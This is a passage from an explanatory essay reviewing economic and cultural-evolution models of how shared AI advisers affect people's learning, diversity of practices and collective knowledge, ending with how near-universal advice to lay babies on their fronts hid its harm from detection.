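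The loss here is under 1%, and it occurs only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59% and 61% of the time. Below that range, one firm would keep its evaluator, and above it, both firms would gain from sharing the algorithm. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, with two firms, the loss is about 4%. Some kinds of error produce no loss. In the Plackett-Luce model, where each place on a list is in effect a new draw from the remaining candidates, a second opinion adds nothing, so every firm should use the most accurate ranking. With 15 candidates and one common type of random error, sharing a ranking can even be better than using an independent one of equal accuracy.

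Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed that firms choosing selfishly always get at least half the best possible total, however many firms and sources of advice there are. That is a guarantee for the worst case, and the firms in the example above get 98.5% of the best total.

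The guarantee holds if no candidate has a negative value and every source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources violate the second condition badly enough, there is no limit to the loss. That condition seems reasonable when mistakes are random, but a widespread misconception violates it. An adviser that had picked up from its sources the false belief that soaking manioc for two nights makes it safer than soaking it for four would put the two methods in the wrong order nearly every time.

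Hiring also differs from farming in that only one firm can hire a given candidate, while any number of farmers can use the same method. Suppose the three candidates are methods of growing maize. Two farmers who follow the shared ranking both use its top method, which is best 60% of the time. If they follow their own judgement, each picks the best method only 57% of the time, but at least one of them picks it 82% of the time. Separate judgement therefore helps the farmers far more than it helped the firms, provided they compare harvests and copy the better method. If they never compare, both do better with the shared ranking.

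### Advice that makes learning less worthwhile

In both of those models, people have as much information of their own as before. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens if good advice makes people stop acquiring their own information.

In their model, a person needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of her own situation, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Knowing the situation is useless without the general knowledge. General knowledge goes out of date because new diseases and treatments keep appearing.

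Effort spent on learning produces both private and public knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system, and if she posts the solution on a public forum, she also helps others who meet the bug later. Acemoglu and his co-authors call what she learns about her own case a private signal and what she adds to common knowledge a public signal. She makes the effort for the private signal, and her share of the public signal is too small to affect her decision.

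They measure knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a person's estimate. If X is the precision of general knowledge, B is what one generation's learning adds to it, and s is the variance that change in the world adds, the next generation starts with

X′ = 1 / (1 / (X + B) + s)

A person's precision about her own situation is

Y = Y₀ + e + a

Here Y₀ is what she knows at the start, e is what she gains from effort, and a is the precision of the AI's advice. In the simplest version of the model, her payoff is G(X) × G(Y) minus the cost of her effort, where G(X) and G(Y) are the chances that her two estimates are close enough.

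Because of that multiplication, she has more reason to learn about her own situation when there is more general knowledge, and less when the AI's advice is better. Good advice already gives her most of what she needs, so her own effort adds less to Y and she studies less. This is a good decision for her, but when everybody makes it, B shrinks and later generations inherit less.

The table applies these equations to invented numbers. Effort costs e²/2, Y₀ is 1, s is 0.1, and B is 30 times the average person's effort. Each row shows the state after many generations.

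| Precision of the AI's advice | Effort, compared with no AI | Right about the general part | Right about own situation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 98% | 73% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 23% | 92% | 92% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 6% | 81% | 97% | 0.79 |
| 6 | 2% | 66% | 99% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 37% | over 99% | 0.37 |

With advice of precision 2, people make less than a quarter of the effort they would make without AI and do considerably better. With advice of precision 6, they do worse than without AI. They know almost everything about their own situations but have lost too much of the general knowledge they need to use that information. Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that, under a mild condition on Y₀, welfare has a single peak and falls once advice becomes accurate enough. In some cases, welfare is highest with no AI. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) cites another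 model of the choice between effort and AI in which people can also end up worse off than before AI.

In the table, general knowledge shrinks but never disappears. Whether it can disappear depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The table uses an elasticity of 1, so a 10% lower reward leads to 10% less effort. The threshold for collapse is an elasticity of 4, at which the same fall in reward cuts effort by about a third.

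The threshold of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to stop X from shrinking with the effort people actually make. When X is close to zero, the effort needed is proportional to X². The reward for learning is proportional to the square root of X, so the effort people make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that exponent is above 2, so actual effort falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks. Acemoglu and his co-authors also show that the threshold changes if people can partly separate learning for themselves from adding to general knowledge.

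Above the threshold, there is a tipping point in how much general knowledge a society has. A society that starts with enough maintains it, but in one that starts with too little, people learn less, so the next generation has even less, until none is left. More accurate advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge vanishes however much the society started with. General knowledge therefore collapses only if people cut their effort sharply and either have very accurate advice or start with too little knowledge.

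This model says hardly anything about lost variation. Everyone in a community is alike and makes the same effort, and the AI fits its advice to each person. Personalisation kept people's choices distinct in the experiments by Matz and her co-authors, but here it is what discourages people from learning. Merging all communities into one always raises welfare, because people then pool more signals, and nothing is lost when a separate tradition disappears. (A related paper, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, finds that replacing specialised local aggregators of knowledge with one global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.)

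In the Price equation, lost variation shrinks the selection term, while lost effort shrinks the transmission term because people make fewer deliberate improvements. A village could suffer either loss without the other. If chatbots caused both, people would have fewer methods to compare and be less able to work out a better one.

### Whether people would stop learning

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that everything depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. Curiosity, professional norms and duty may keep people learning even when they could get the answer without effort. Doctors, lawyers and engineers also have licences, reputations and legal liability to think of. The elasticity probably differs between fields, so knowledge could be safe in medicine and at risk elsewhere, which a model with one typical person can't show.

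Acemoglu and his co-authors accept part of this, since they say compulsory medical training lowers the elasticity. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published their paper, says that where learning is "sticky" in this way, AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it.

But the practices most relevant to cultural evolution have less of this protection. People don't need a licence to wean a baby or plant manioc. Parents feel a strong duty to feed their child well, but they can fulfil it by following good advice without learning why it is good. Curiosity may do more than duty to keep them learning, though it is hard to say how much curiosity they have left after a long day's work.

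The best evidence that people are cutting back comes from Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they find. Nobody has shown that knowledge is shrinking across a whole society.

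Kallel and El Louadi also criticise the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, citing AlphaFold's protein structures as a counterexample. An extension in the original paper partly addresses this criticism. In it, AI produces some general knowledge, so the stock can no longer fall to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it. But the extension holds AI's contribution fixed. If that contribution grew with the accuracy of AI's advice, general knowledge could increase.

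Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that a regulator could add random errors to AI advice. The regulator would first suppress the advice altogether until people had rebuilt their knowledge, then cap its accuracy at the best level. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company wants to make its product worse and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit. A cap would also immediately harm people who ask about a sick child.

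In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins replies that the model treats each generation as identical people who make one decision and disappear, while real generations overlap. In every human population that researchers have studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age, and many of them spend their time passing on what they know. A grandmother teaches because she cares about her grandchildren, so she doesn't teach less when a chatbot makes learning less rewarding for young people. Robbins argues that even a small group of such people would keep general knowledge from falling to zero.

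The equations support her, and the effect is large because small additions to general knowledge matter more when little of it is left. With the numbers used in the table, if 1% of the original effort continued however good the AI became, people would still be right about the general part at least 61% of the time. If 10% continued, they would be right at least 86% of the time, compared with 98% before AI.

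But today's older experts learned what they know when they had no chatbot to ask, and if young people learn little now, there will be fewer experts in forty years. The model by Acemoglu and his co-authors can't show whether this will happen, because nobody in it grows old, and Robbins doesn't say how the next generation of experts would form. Older people may matter even more for variation than for effort. They learned from different teachers in different places and still use methods that a chatbot may never recommend. As long as those methods stay in use, their neighbours can compare the results.

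## How a shared adviser affects a group's search for better practices

The maize district in the earlier example had only three methods, so farmers who copied the best harvests ended up with the best method. But a real farming method combines many choices, and nobody may have tried the best combination yet. Copying success can prevent a group from finding it, because people give up their own half-developed methods for a neighbour's finished one. Researchers studied this problem in laboratory groups and computer simulations long before ChatGPT, and some have since added an AI adviser to the simulations.

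### How copying can end a search too early

Suppose a maize farmer has to choose when to sow, how far apart to set the plants, and whether to grow beans between the rows. The table gives invented harvests in sacks per field.

| Sowing and spacing | Without beans | With beans |
|---|---|---|
| Early, wide | 10 | 7 |
| Late, wide | 8 | 9 |
| Early, close | 9 | 10 |
| Late, close | 11 | 13 |

A farmer who sows early, with wide spacing and no beans, harvests 10 sacks. Her method is a local peak because changing any one of these choices would reduce her harvest to 7, 8 or 9 sacks. She would have to change all three to reach 13. Her neighbour sows late, with wide spacing and no beans, and harvests 8. He can get 11 next year by planting closer together, and 13 the year after by adding beans. If he copies her now, he gains two sacks immediately, but neither of them is likely to discover the 13-sack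 method. If they ignore each other for two years and then compare harvests, both can use that method.

Researchers often simulate such problems with an NK landscape, which is a much larger table of this kind. N is the number of choices, each with two options. Each choice contributes to the result, and K is the number of other choices that affect its contribution. The computer draws the contributions at random and averages them. If K is 0, people can improve each choice separately, so there is only one peak and everyone can reach it. If K is N − 1, the largest possible value, any change redraws every contribution, so similar combinations have unrelated results. Each combination then has one chance in N + 1 of beating its N neighbours, so a landscape with 20 choices has about 50,000 peaks among its roughly one million combinations.

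In 2007, Lazer and Friedman put simulated problem-solvers on such a landscape. Each one tried single changes and, every few rounds, copied the best solution among its contacts if that was better than its own. Frequent copying improved results in the short term but worsened them in the long run, because groups got stuck on local peaks, according to O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025) in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*. Groups also ended up worse off when everyone saw everyone else's solution than when members saw only their nearest neighbours', as Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) report in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*.

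The slower groups benefit from transient diversity, which means differences in approach that last long enough for the group to find the better one. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) illustrates this with the history of peptic ulcers. From the late nineteenth century, some doctors blamed bacteria for the ulcers and others stomach acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found none, because he used a stain that doesn't clearly show the species responsible. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial explanation for about twenty years. A Greek doctor who successfully treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958 could not publish his results, and the authorities fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later revived the explanation and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Each researcher had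 good reason to trust a large, careful study, but once nearly all of them were working on acid, hardly anyone was in a position to discover the mistake.

Zollman's simulations reduce this to a choice between two treatments. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains an early version. Up to ten doctors know that an old drug cures 50% of patients. A new drug cures 50.1%, but the doctors don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better, then revises her opinion using her own results and those of her contacts. Only patients who take the new drug provide evidence about it, so if all the doctors stop using it, they never learn that it is better.

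The drugs differ so little that the new one will cure fewer than 500 of a doctor's 1,000 patients about 46% of the time. If all the doctors see all the results, a run of bad results can lead them all to abandon the new drug at once. If they form a ring, in which each sees only two colleagues' results, some doctors don't see the bad results and keep using the new drug, and their later results can lead the others to return to it. Zollman found that rings took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug.

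Doctors with strong initial opinions have a similar effect, because it takes many bad results to change their minds. But when Zollman combined strong opinions with few contacts, the doctors never came to agree. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* raises the same concern about research in general, since whatever keeps scientists' approaches diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. For example, patients with ulcers don't benefit today if their doctor still doubts that bacteria cause them.

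Separated groups can also discover different parts of a solution. Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this with a game, described in *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, in which players mixed six ingredients to make more powerful ones. The discoveries followed two separate lines, and players could make the most powerful product only by combining the last ingredient from each. In some groups of six, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures after each round. Other groups were split into three pairs that exchanged members twice, according to *Collective minds*. Only the groups split into pairs combined the two lines. Pairs that didn't know about each other's work could follow different lines, and the exchanges later brought their discoveries together.

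Hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps and visit each other may benefit in the same way. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* gives the example of the BaYaka, who use 32 medicinal plants, although no individual in the study knew all of them. The review reports that a moderate amount of contact can be best, because too much leads everyone to the same solutions and too little keeps people from combining different ones.

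If all three pairs in the game had asked the same chatbot which ingredients to mix first, they would probably have followed the same line and had nothing to combine. But a chatbot that already had information about both lines could have told them to combine the results.

### When more contact helps

In some experiments with people, groups have searched better when they shared more. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. Well-connected groups, where good solutions spread quickly, did better than groups where they spread slowly, even though the problem was of a kind that should have favoured slow spread. People in the well-connected groups also explored more, as Barkoczi and Galesic note, so quick sharing did not make them settle on a solution too soon.

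Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite when they asked 180 people with statistical skills to improve models of complex data. They ran 16 competitions, each between a team that shared solutions quickly and a team that shared them slowly. The team that shared slowly won every time, both on its best solution and on its members' average. In this experiment, people switched only to solutions that were better than their own.

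Barkoczi and Galesic offer an explanation for such contradictions. They simulated groups of 100 people on an NK landscape with 15 choices, in which the contribution of each choice depended on seven others. Groups whose members copied the best solution among three contacts did better with slow networks, while groups whose members copied the most common solution did better with fast ones. Participants in Mason and Watts's experiments were especially likely to copy a solution that several of their contacts shared, which may be why fast networks helped them. Copying the most common solution also gave the best results in the long run, because it spread good ideas without immediately drawing everybody to the current best solution. *Better than best* similarly concludes that groups do better if members copy any solution better than their own instead of always copying the best one.

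Language models learn to repeat common claims, so their users in effect copy the majority. Whether this is harmless depends on how many people the majority is drawn from. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, groups did worse on landscapes with many peaks when people copied the most common solution among nine contacts instead of three. Suppose one household in ten uses a better practice and the rest all use the same inferior one. The better practice will be in the majority in about 3% of random samples of three households, and in less than 0.1% of samples of nine. If a model always recommended the most common practice in millions of texts, it would almost never recommend the better one. However, no simulation in this group of studies tested samples of that size, and a model can mention a rare practice that a person's three neighbours have never heard of.

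Rosenstock and her co-authors reran Zollman's simulations with many more settings and found that having fewer contacts helps only when learning is hard, which happens when the group is small, the treatments are nearly equal, or each round produces little data. With ten doctors and a new drug that cures 51% of patients, the ring's advantage was below 2 percentage points. The advantage disappeared at 52.5%, because at that rate a doctor has only about a 5% chance of seeing fewer than 500 cures in 1,000 patients. In groups of 100 doctors with the original 50.1% drug, the ring always settled on the better drug and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time. The fully connected group took an average of 20 rounds to agree, and the ring took an average of 1,977.

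These results weaken the case for keeping people apart, but Rosenstock and colleagues found that the need for transient diversity held up in all the models they discuss. Groups can also preserve this diversity by experimenting, as in another model, by Kummerfeld and Zollman, where people sometimes try the treatment that seems worse. When Rosenstock and her colleagues reran that model, a ring did better than a fully connected group if people experimented 5% of the time, but worse if they experimented 35% of the time. Sharing results freely does little harm as long as enough people keep trying other things.

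Household practices are probably in the range where learning is hard. A mother sees the effects of a feeding rule on a few children, not 1,000 patients, and good rules may be only slightly better than bad ones. Millions of families follow such rules, but unless somebody pools their results, each family learns only from the few other families it knows.

Sharing a chatbot also differs from having many contacts. The fully connected doctors did well because each of them saw the latest results of 99 others. A farmer who asks a chatbot gets a recommendation based mostly on what people had written before the company trained the model, and other farmers usually don't learn how her harvest went. Her practices may become more like other farmers' without her learning anything from their harvests this year, so the finding that well-connected groups search better only weakly supports sharing a chatbot.

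How people use the advice may also matter. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) studied networks of 16 people and found that dense clusters of contacts led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. A chatbot may therefore do less damage if people ask it for facts and draw their own conclusions. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between copying a solution and working with someone to find one that neither could have reached alone. In its simulations, fast networks were better for groups that mainly collaborated, and slow networks were better for groups that mainly copied. A fully connected group did best by collaborating first and then copying.

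All these findings depend on conditions that nobody has measured for chatbot users. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* compared many patterns of contact and concluded that the best pattern under some conditions can be the worst under others. Chance was as likely as the pattern of contacts to affect the outcome.

### Simulated groups with an AI adviser

O'Brien and his co-authors added an AI adviser to Lazer and Friedman's model. They simulated 100 scientists on a landscape with N = 20 and K = 5. In each round, a scientist copies her best contact, asks the AI, or tries a random change to one of her 20 choices. She adopts a solution only if it improves on her own.

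O'Brien and his co-authors tested two kinds of adviser, both of which can change only the last four of a person's 20 choices. The shared adviser passes on the last four choices of one of the most successful scientists, regardless of the other 16 choices of the person asking. The personalised adviser tries all 16 possible combinations of the last four choices with that person's other choices and recommends the best. The researchers compared communities in which everyone had the shared adviser, everyone had the personalised one, a random half had the personalised one, or nobody had any AI. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

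In one study the AI replaced some of the scientists' learning from colleagues, and in the other it replaced some of their own experiments. The query rate is the chance that a scientist asks the AI when she has the option. Scientists learn from others in only a quarter of rounds, so the same query rate means different amounts of AI use in the two studies. The table gives the share of rounds that a scientist with AI spends on each activity, and which community did best in the long run.

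| AI replaces | Query rate | Copies a colleague | Asks the AI | Tries a change | Best community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from colleagues | 0.25 | 19% | 6% | 75% | All personalised |
| Learning from colleagues | 0.75 | 6% | 19% | 75% | Half with AI |
| Own experiments | 0.25 | 25% | 19% | 56% | All personalised, narrowly |
| Own experiments | 0.75 | 25% | 56% | 19% | Half with AI |

When the shared adviser replaced learning from colleagues at the low query rate, it helped at first, and the community kept pace in the early rounds with the community that had personalised advice. The solutions of scientists who shared the adviser then became similar faster than those of scientists without AI, and their community settled on a poor solution. When the adviser replaced the scientists' own experiments, the community that shared it always did worst.

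The shared adviser hinders the search in two ways. Early on, it gives many people the same four choices, which reduces transient diversity. Later, the four choices that suit the most successful scientist often clash with the 16 other choices a different scientist has made, just as beans raise the harvest in a closely planted field but lower it in one sown early and planted wide. That scientist rejects the advice and keeps her own approach, but she has used up a round in which she could have tried something else.

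Personalised advice avoids the clash, and at the low query rate the community that used it stayed about as diverse as one without AI. But once the adviser has found the best of the 16 combinations for a scientist, asking again is useless until she changes one of her other choices. A scientist who spends 56% of her rounds on the AI and only 19% on experiments will therefore waste many queries, and in that study the community with personalised advice ended up behind the one with no AI. On a much more rugged landscape (K = 10), however, frequent queries helped users of the personalised adviser.

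A community in which only half the members had AI avoided most of this loss. Members with AI made large gains early, members without it kept experimenting, and each half could copy the other's successes. In the word-guessing game by Li and her co-authors, people and AI also did best together. The time between consultations may matter too. *Collective cognition*, a summary of Lazer's research, reports that people who influence each other only intermittently keep the benefits of constant influence.

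The scientists in these simulations don't defer to the AI. They know immediately, and without losing anything, whether a suggestion would improve their results, and they ignore it if it wouldn't. Bad advice can't directly hurt them, so the only damage comes from becoming alike and wasting rounds. A family that follows a bad feeding rule for years before seeing the results would suffer both kinds of damage, plus the harm from the rule itself.

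The simulations probably overstate the benefits of personalisation. The personalised adviser knows exactly how well all 16 combinations would work for each user, whereas a chatbot that knows a farmer's soil and crops has not tried 16 methods on her field. Some of the personalised adviser's advantage over the shared one comes from knowing these results, which personalisation alone wouldn't provide. The half-and-half community used only the personalised adviser, so its success doesn't show that a shared adviser would be safe if half the population avoided it.

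### Higher average skill, slower progress

An NK landscape has a best solution, and the search ends when people find it. Some skills, however, can keep improving for generations. Joseph Henrich modelled this kind of improvement in 2004. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most fall short, but their results vary, and occasionally someone surpasses the person they copied. The next generation then copies this more skilled person.

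If N people learn this way, the skill of the best person changes in each generation by an average of

−α + β × (ln N + 0.577)

The copying loss, α, measures how far a typical learner falls below the person she copies, and β measures how widely learners' results spread. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail that is suited to modelling the best of several attempts. The highest of N draws from this curve follows the same curve shifted right by β × ln N. The number 0.577 appears because the average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577 × β above its peak.

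With α = 5 and β = 1, skill improves only if there are more than about 83 learners. In a smaller population, too few people exceed the person they copied, and the skill gradually declines. Henrich used the model to explain how the people of Tasmania could have lost useful skills.

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) applied this model to two ways of using AI. Light users ask for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while heavy users let the AI produce most of the result. Zhong et al. assume that both kinds of use reduce copying loss and spread, and that heavy use reduces them more. In their main example, light use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, and heavy use halves both. The table applies these reductions to 1,000 learners who start with α = 5 and β = 1.

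| Way of learning | α | β | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Change in the best skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Light use | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Heavy use | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Heavy AI users have the highest average skill when everyone copies the same person. But their best skill improves only half as fast as that of people without AI, because few heavy users end up far above or below the average. Light users' skills stay almost as varied as those of people without AI, and they make fewer mistakes, so they progress fastest.

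In a mixed population, this creates a conflict between what is good for each person and what is good for everyone, as in the models of deference. Suppose half of the 1,000 learners are light users and half are heavy users. On average, the best light user will surpass the person she copied by 2.5, and the best heavy user by only 0.9, so the light users produce most of the progress. But the average heavy user is 1.2 ahead of the average light user, because she can copy the light users' discoveries with fewer mistakes. People looking for a successful way of using AI will therefore tend to choose heavy use. When Zhong and his co-authors let people copy each other's way of using AI across the whole population, only heavy use survived.

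Zhong and his co-authors also compared populations that started with 10% light users of AI with populations that started with 10% heavy users. Heavy use produced higher skill at first, but light use overtook it after 18 generations. If everyone in each population had been a light or heavy user from the start, the equation suggests that the light users would have been ahead by the second generation. A generation in this model is one round of learning, which could take a few months for a style of illustration and decades for a way of raising children.

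Light use isn't always best. The next table changes only how hard the skill is to copy, keeping β at 1, the number of learners at 1,000, and the proportional reductions the same.

| Copying loss without AI | No AI | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.5 | +6.3 | +3.2 |
| 5 | +2.5 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| 12 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −2.3 |

The population does best without AI if a skill is easy to copy, because AI then has few mistakes to prevent. If the skill is very hard to copy, the population does best with heavy use, but the skill still declines, only more slowly. With these reductions, heavy use overtakes light use when α reaches about 11.2, and by then the skill is declining in all three cases. Slowing the decline could still be valuable, for instance in a small community that is forgetting a difficult craft.

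Halving both α and β halves the change, whether it is a gain or a loss. This form of heavy use therefore slows the improvement of a skill that people can sustain and the decline of one they can't. A tool that halved copying loss but left the spread unchanged would help in both cases.

Population size matters as well. With α = 5 and a million learners instead of 1,000, the best skill rises by 9.4 per generation without AI, 9.7 with light use and 4.7 with heavy use. Heavy use costs more in a large population because there would otherwise be more exceptional learners, and Zhong and colleagues found the same in their simulations. (A remark in their supplement that large populations can better afford heavy use contradicts both this result and their own formula.)

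### When groups keep to themselves

Zhong and his co-authors then looked for conditions in which light use could win. They divided 1,000 people into three groups. One started without AI, one with 10% light users and one with 10% heavy users. People learned skills only within their own group, but could copy a way of using AI from anyone they met.

With no boundaries between groups, heavy use of AI took over everywhere. In a simulation where 85% of encounters were reserved for members of the same group, light use spread to all three groups. The boundary gave the group of light users time to build a lead before heavy use could spread into it, and people in other groups then copied the light users. Light use also took over in a population of ten groups.

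How strong a group boundary light use needs depends on the other assumptions. In another test with different reductions in α and β, light use spread only when more than 90% of encounters were within the group. Below that level, it sometimes gained ground before heavy use displaced it. Real boundaries may be less protective than the simulated ones because people can also learn skills from other groups. If heavy users could copy the best light user in another group, they would benefit from that group's progress while keeping their own advantage.

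Group boundaries can also help light use prevail over heavy use when the population would do better without AI. In the test that needed a boundary above 90%, light use reduced copying loss by 20% and spread by 50%, while heavy use reduced them by 30% and 75%. For the skill with α = 5 and β = 1, the equation then gives a decline of 0.3 per generation with light use and 1.6 with heavy use, compared with a gain of 2.5 without AI.

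Zhong and his co-authors assumed the values of α and β rather than measuring them. They say that they chose starting values that made the simulation sensitive to AI, and chose reductions for the group simulations from the range in which light use can benefit a group. With the starting values they list for their first simulations, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the equation gives light use an advantage of less than half a percent over no AI. A slightly larger reduction in spread would make light use worse than no AI. AI users' stories varied less in experiments, which gives some support to the assumption that β falls, but those experiments mostly recorded one task rather than skills that people passed on for generations.

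Henrich's model is also uncertain. Zhong and his co-authors note that researchers have often cited it without testing it directly. The model's equation implies that larger populations should have more complex technology, other things being equal, but Aoki (2018), which they cite, discusses the absence of a correlation between population size and the number of tools among hunter-gatherers.

AI might also speed up learning. If heavy users could complete two rounds of learning in the time that people without AI need for one, they would improve as fast as those people. With α = 5, they would need to complete two and a half rounds in that time to match light users. This speedup would help with skills such as programming, where people see their results within hours. It would help much less with farming or raising children, because AI can't make crops or children grow faster. Zhong and his co-authors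 mention faster learning but do not model it.

Their equation also assumes that learners' results vary independently, which may not be true if everyone consults the same model. If the model steers many people towards the same departures from the old method, 1,000 learners will make fewer than 1,000 separate attempts. In the example, light AI use would lose its advantage over no AI if learners made fewer than about 520 separate attempts. With only 100, the best skill would rise by 0.9 per generation instead of 3.1.

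## How a mistake that everyone shares is found or missed

When people's practices become more alike, they may fail to notice that a common practice does harm. If a feeding rule makes one child in a hundred ill, hardly any parent has reason to suspect it. To detect the harm, somebody has to compare illness rates in families who follow the rule and families who don't, and there must be enough of both.

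### How many dissenters a comparison needs

Suppose N farmers grow maize, and a share p of them follow a chatbot's advice. The simplest estimate of the advice's effect is the difference between their average harvest and that of the other farmers. But harvests also vary for other reasons, such as soil and luck. If s is the standard deviation of harvests within each group, the first average has a variance of s² / (N × p) and the second a variance of s² / (N × (1 − p)). Adding the two and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate from the truth:

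standard error = s / √(N × p × (1 − p))

The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when half the farmers follow the advice and 0.0099 when 99% do. An equally precise estimate therefore requires about 25 times as many farmers when 99% follow the advice. The table assumes 10,000 farmers and a standard deviation of 3 sacks per field.

| Share who follow the advice | Farmers who do something else | Standard error, in sacks | Farmers needed to match the first row |
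|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.10 | 28,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.30 | 253,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.95 | 2.5 million |
| 100% | 0 | no comparison | no number is enough |

Researchers usually want an effect to be at least twice its standard error before they take it seriously. Advice that reduced these farmers' harvest by half a sack per field would be easy to detect if 90% of them followed it, but not if 99% did.

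When nearly everyone follows the advice, the standard error is roughly s divided by the square root of the number of people who don't, so precision depends on the number of dissenters rather than their share. If 1% of a country's ten million farmers dissent, that is 100,000 people, and a statistics office that recorded every harvest would have a standard error of about 0.01 sacks. In a village of 100 households, 1% is a single household, and a farmer comparing her neighbours' harvests would have a standard error of 3 sacks. As deference spreads, neighbours therefore lose the ability to find mistakes long before institutions with large records do.

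Detecting rare harms requires much larger groups. Suppose 1 in 1,000 babies who sleep in one position die, and 3 in 1,000 who sleep in another. If 50,000 babies sleep each way, about 50 and 150 of them will die, and the difference is clear. If 99,000 sleep in the dangerous position, about one of the other 1,000 will die. If both positions were equally dangerous, about three of those 1,000 would die, but chance would still produce one death or none about 20% of the time.

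A large sample also can't correct for differences between people who follow advice and people who don't. Farmers who ignore a chatbot may be poorer than the others, or more skilled. When nearly everyone follows a practice, the exceptions can be very unusual people. For example, doctors now recommend that all babies sleep on their backs, and *Sleep position and sleep apnea in newborns* investigated whether this worsens pauses in breathing among babies at high risk of them. A randomised trial would have raised safety concerns, so the researchers studied hospital patients for whom staff make exceptions. Some had a spinal defect and lay on their sides or fronts to keep pressure off the surgical wound. These babies can provide evidence about breathing in different positions, but they differ from healthy babies in many other ways.

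### Advice to lay babies on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death, is a baby's sudden death for which investigators can find no cause. For decades, experts gave parents advice that made it more likely. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues traced this advice through 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain and compared it with the results of 40 studies.

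The first book in their collection to recommend that babies sleep on their fronts dates from 1943, and many books gave this advice between the mid-1950s and 1988. One was Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care*, which recommended back sleeping in its 1955 edition and front sleeping in 1956. Spock later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of its head. Other authors repeated his reasons, but nobody had tested whether front sleeping was safe.

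An early warning came in 1944, when Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noted that two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at the time slept in other positions. Health officials began a campaign against front sleeping. A year later, a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. He concluded that front sleeping did not suffocate babies, and the campaign soon ended.

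Two later studies compared the sleeping positions of babies who had died with those of similar living babies. Nobody combined their results at the time, but together the data available by 1970 showed that the odds of cot death were about 2.9 times as high for babies on their fronts as for babies on their backs. The estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47), but chance alone was an unlikely explanation. The second study's author doubted his own finding, and most researchers treated sleeping position as one of many possible risk factors.

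No further study of sleeping position appeared until 1986, although several researchers had collected data in the meantime. The first overview came out in 1988, and Britain began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. So the advice lasted nearly half a century, including about 20 years in which the evidence against it was already in print. Newspapers did little to speed up the change. *Informal knowledge transfer in the period before formal health education programmes* found 249 articles on cot death in *The Times* and the *Guardian* between 1985 and 1991. Only 20 mentioned sleeping position, and 13 of those appeared in 1991.

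Once the advice changed, cot deaths fell by 50% to 70% in many countries. Gilbert and her co-authors estimate that front sleeping had caused 11,000 extra deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the first figure crude, because it assumes the death rate without front sleeping would have matched that of the year after the campaign.

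### Why the harm was hard to see

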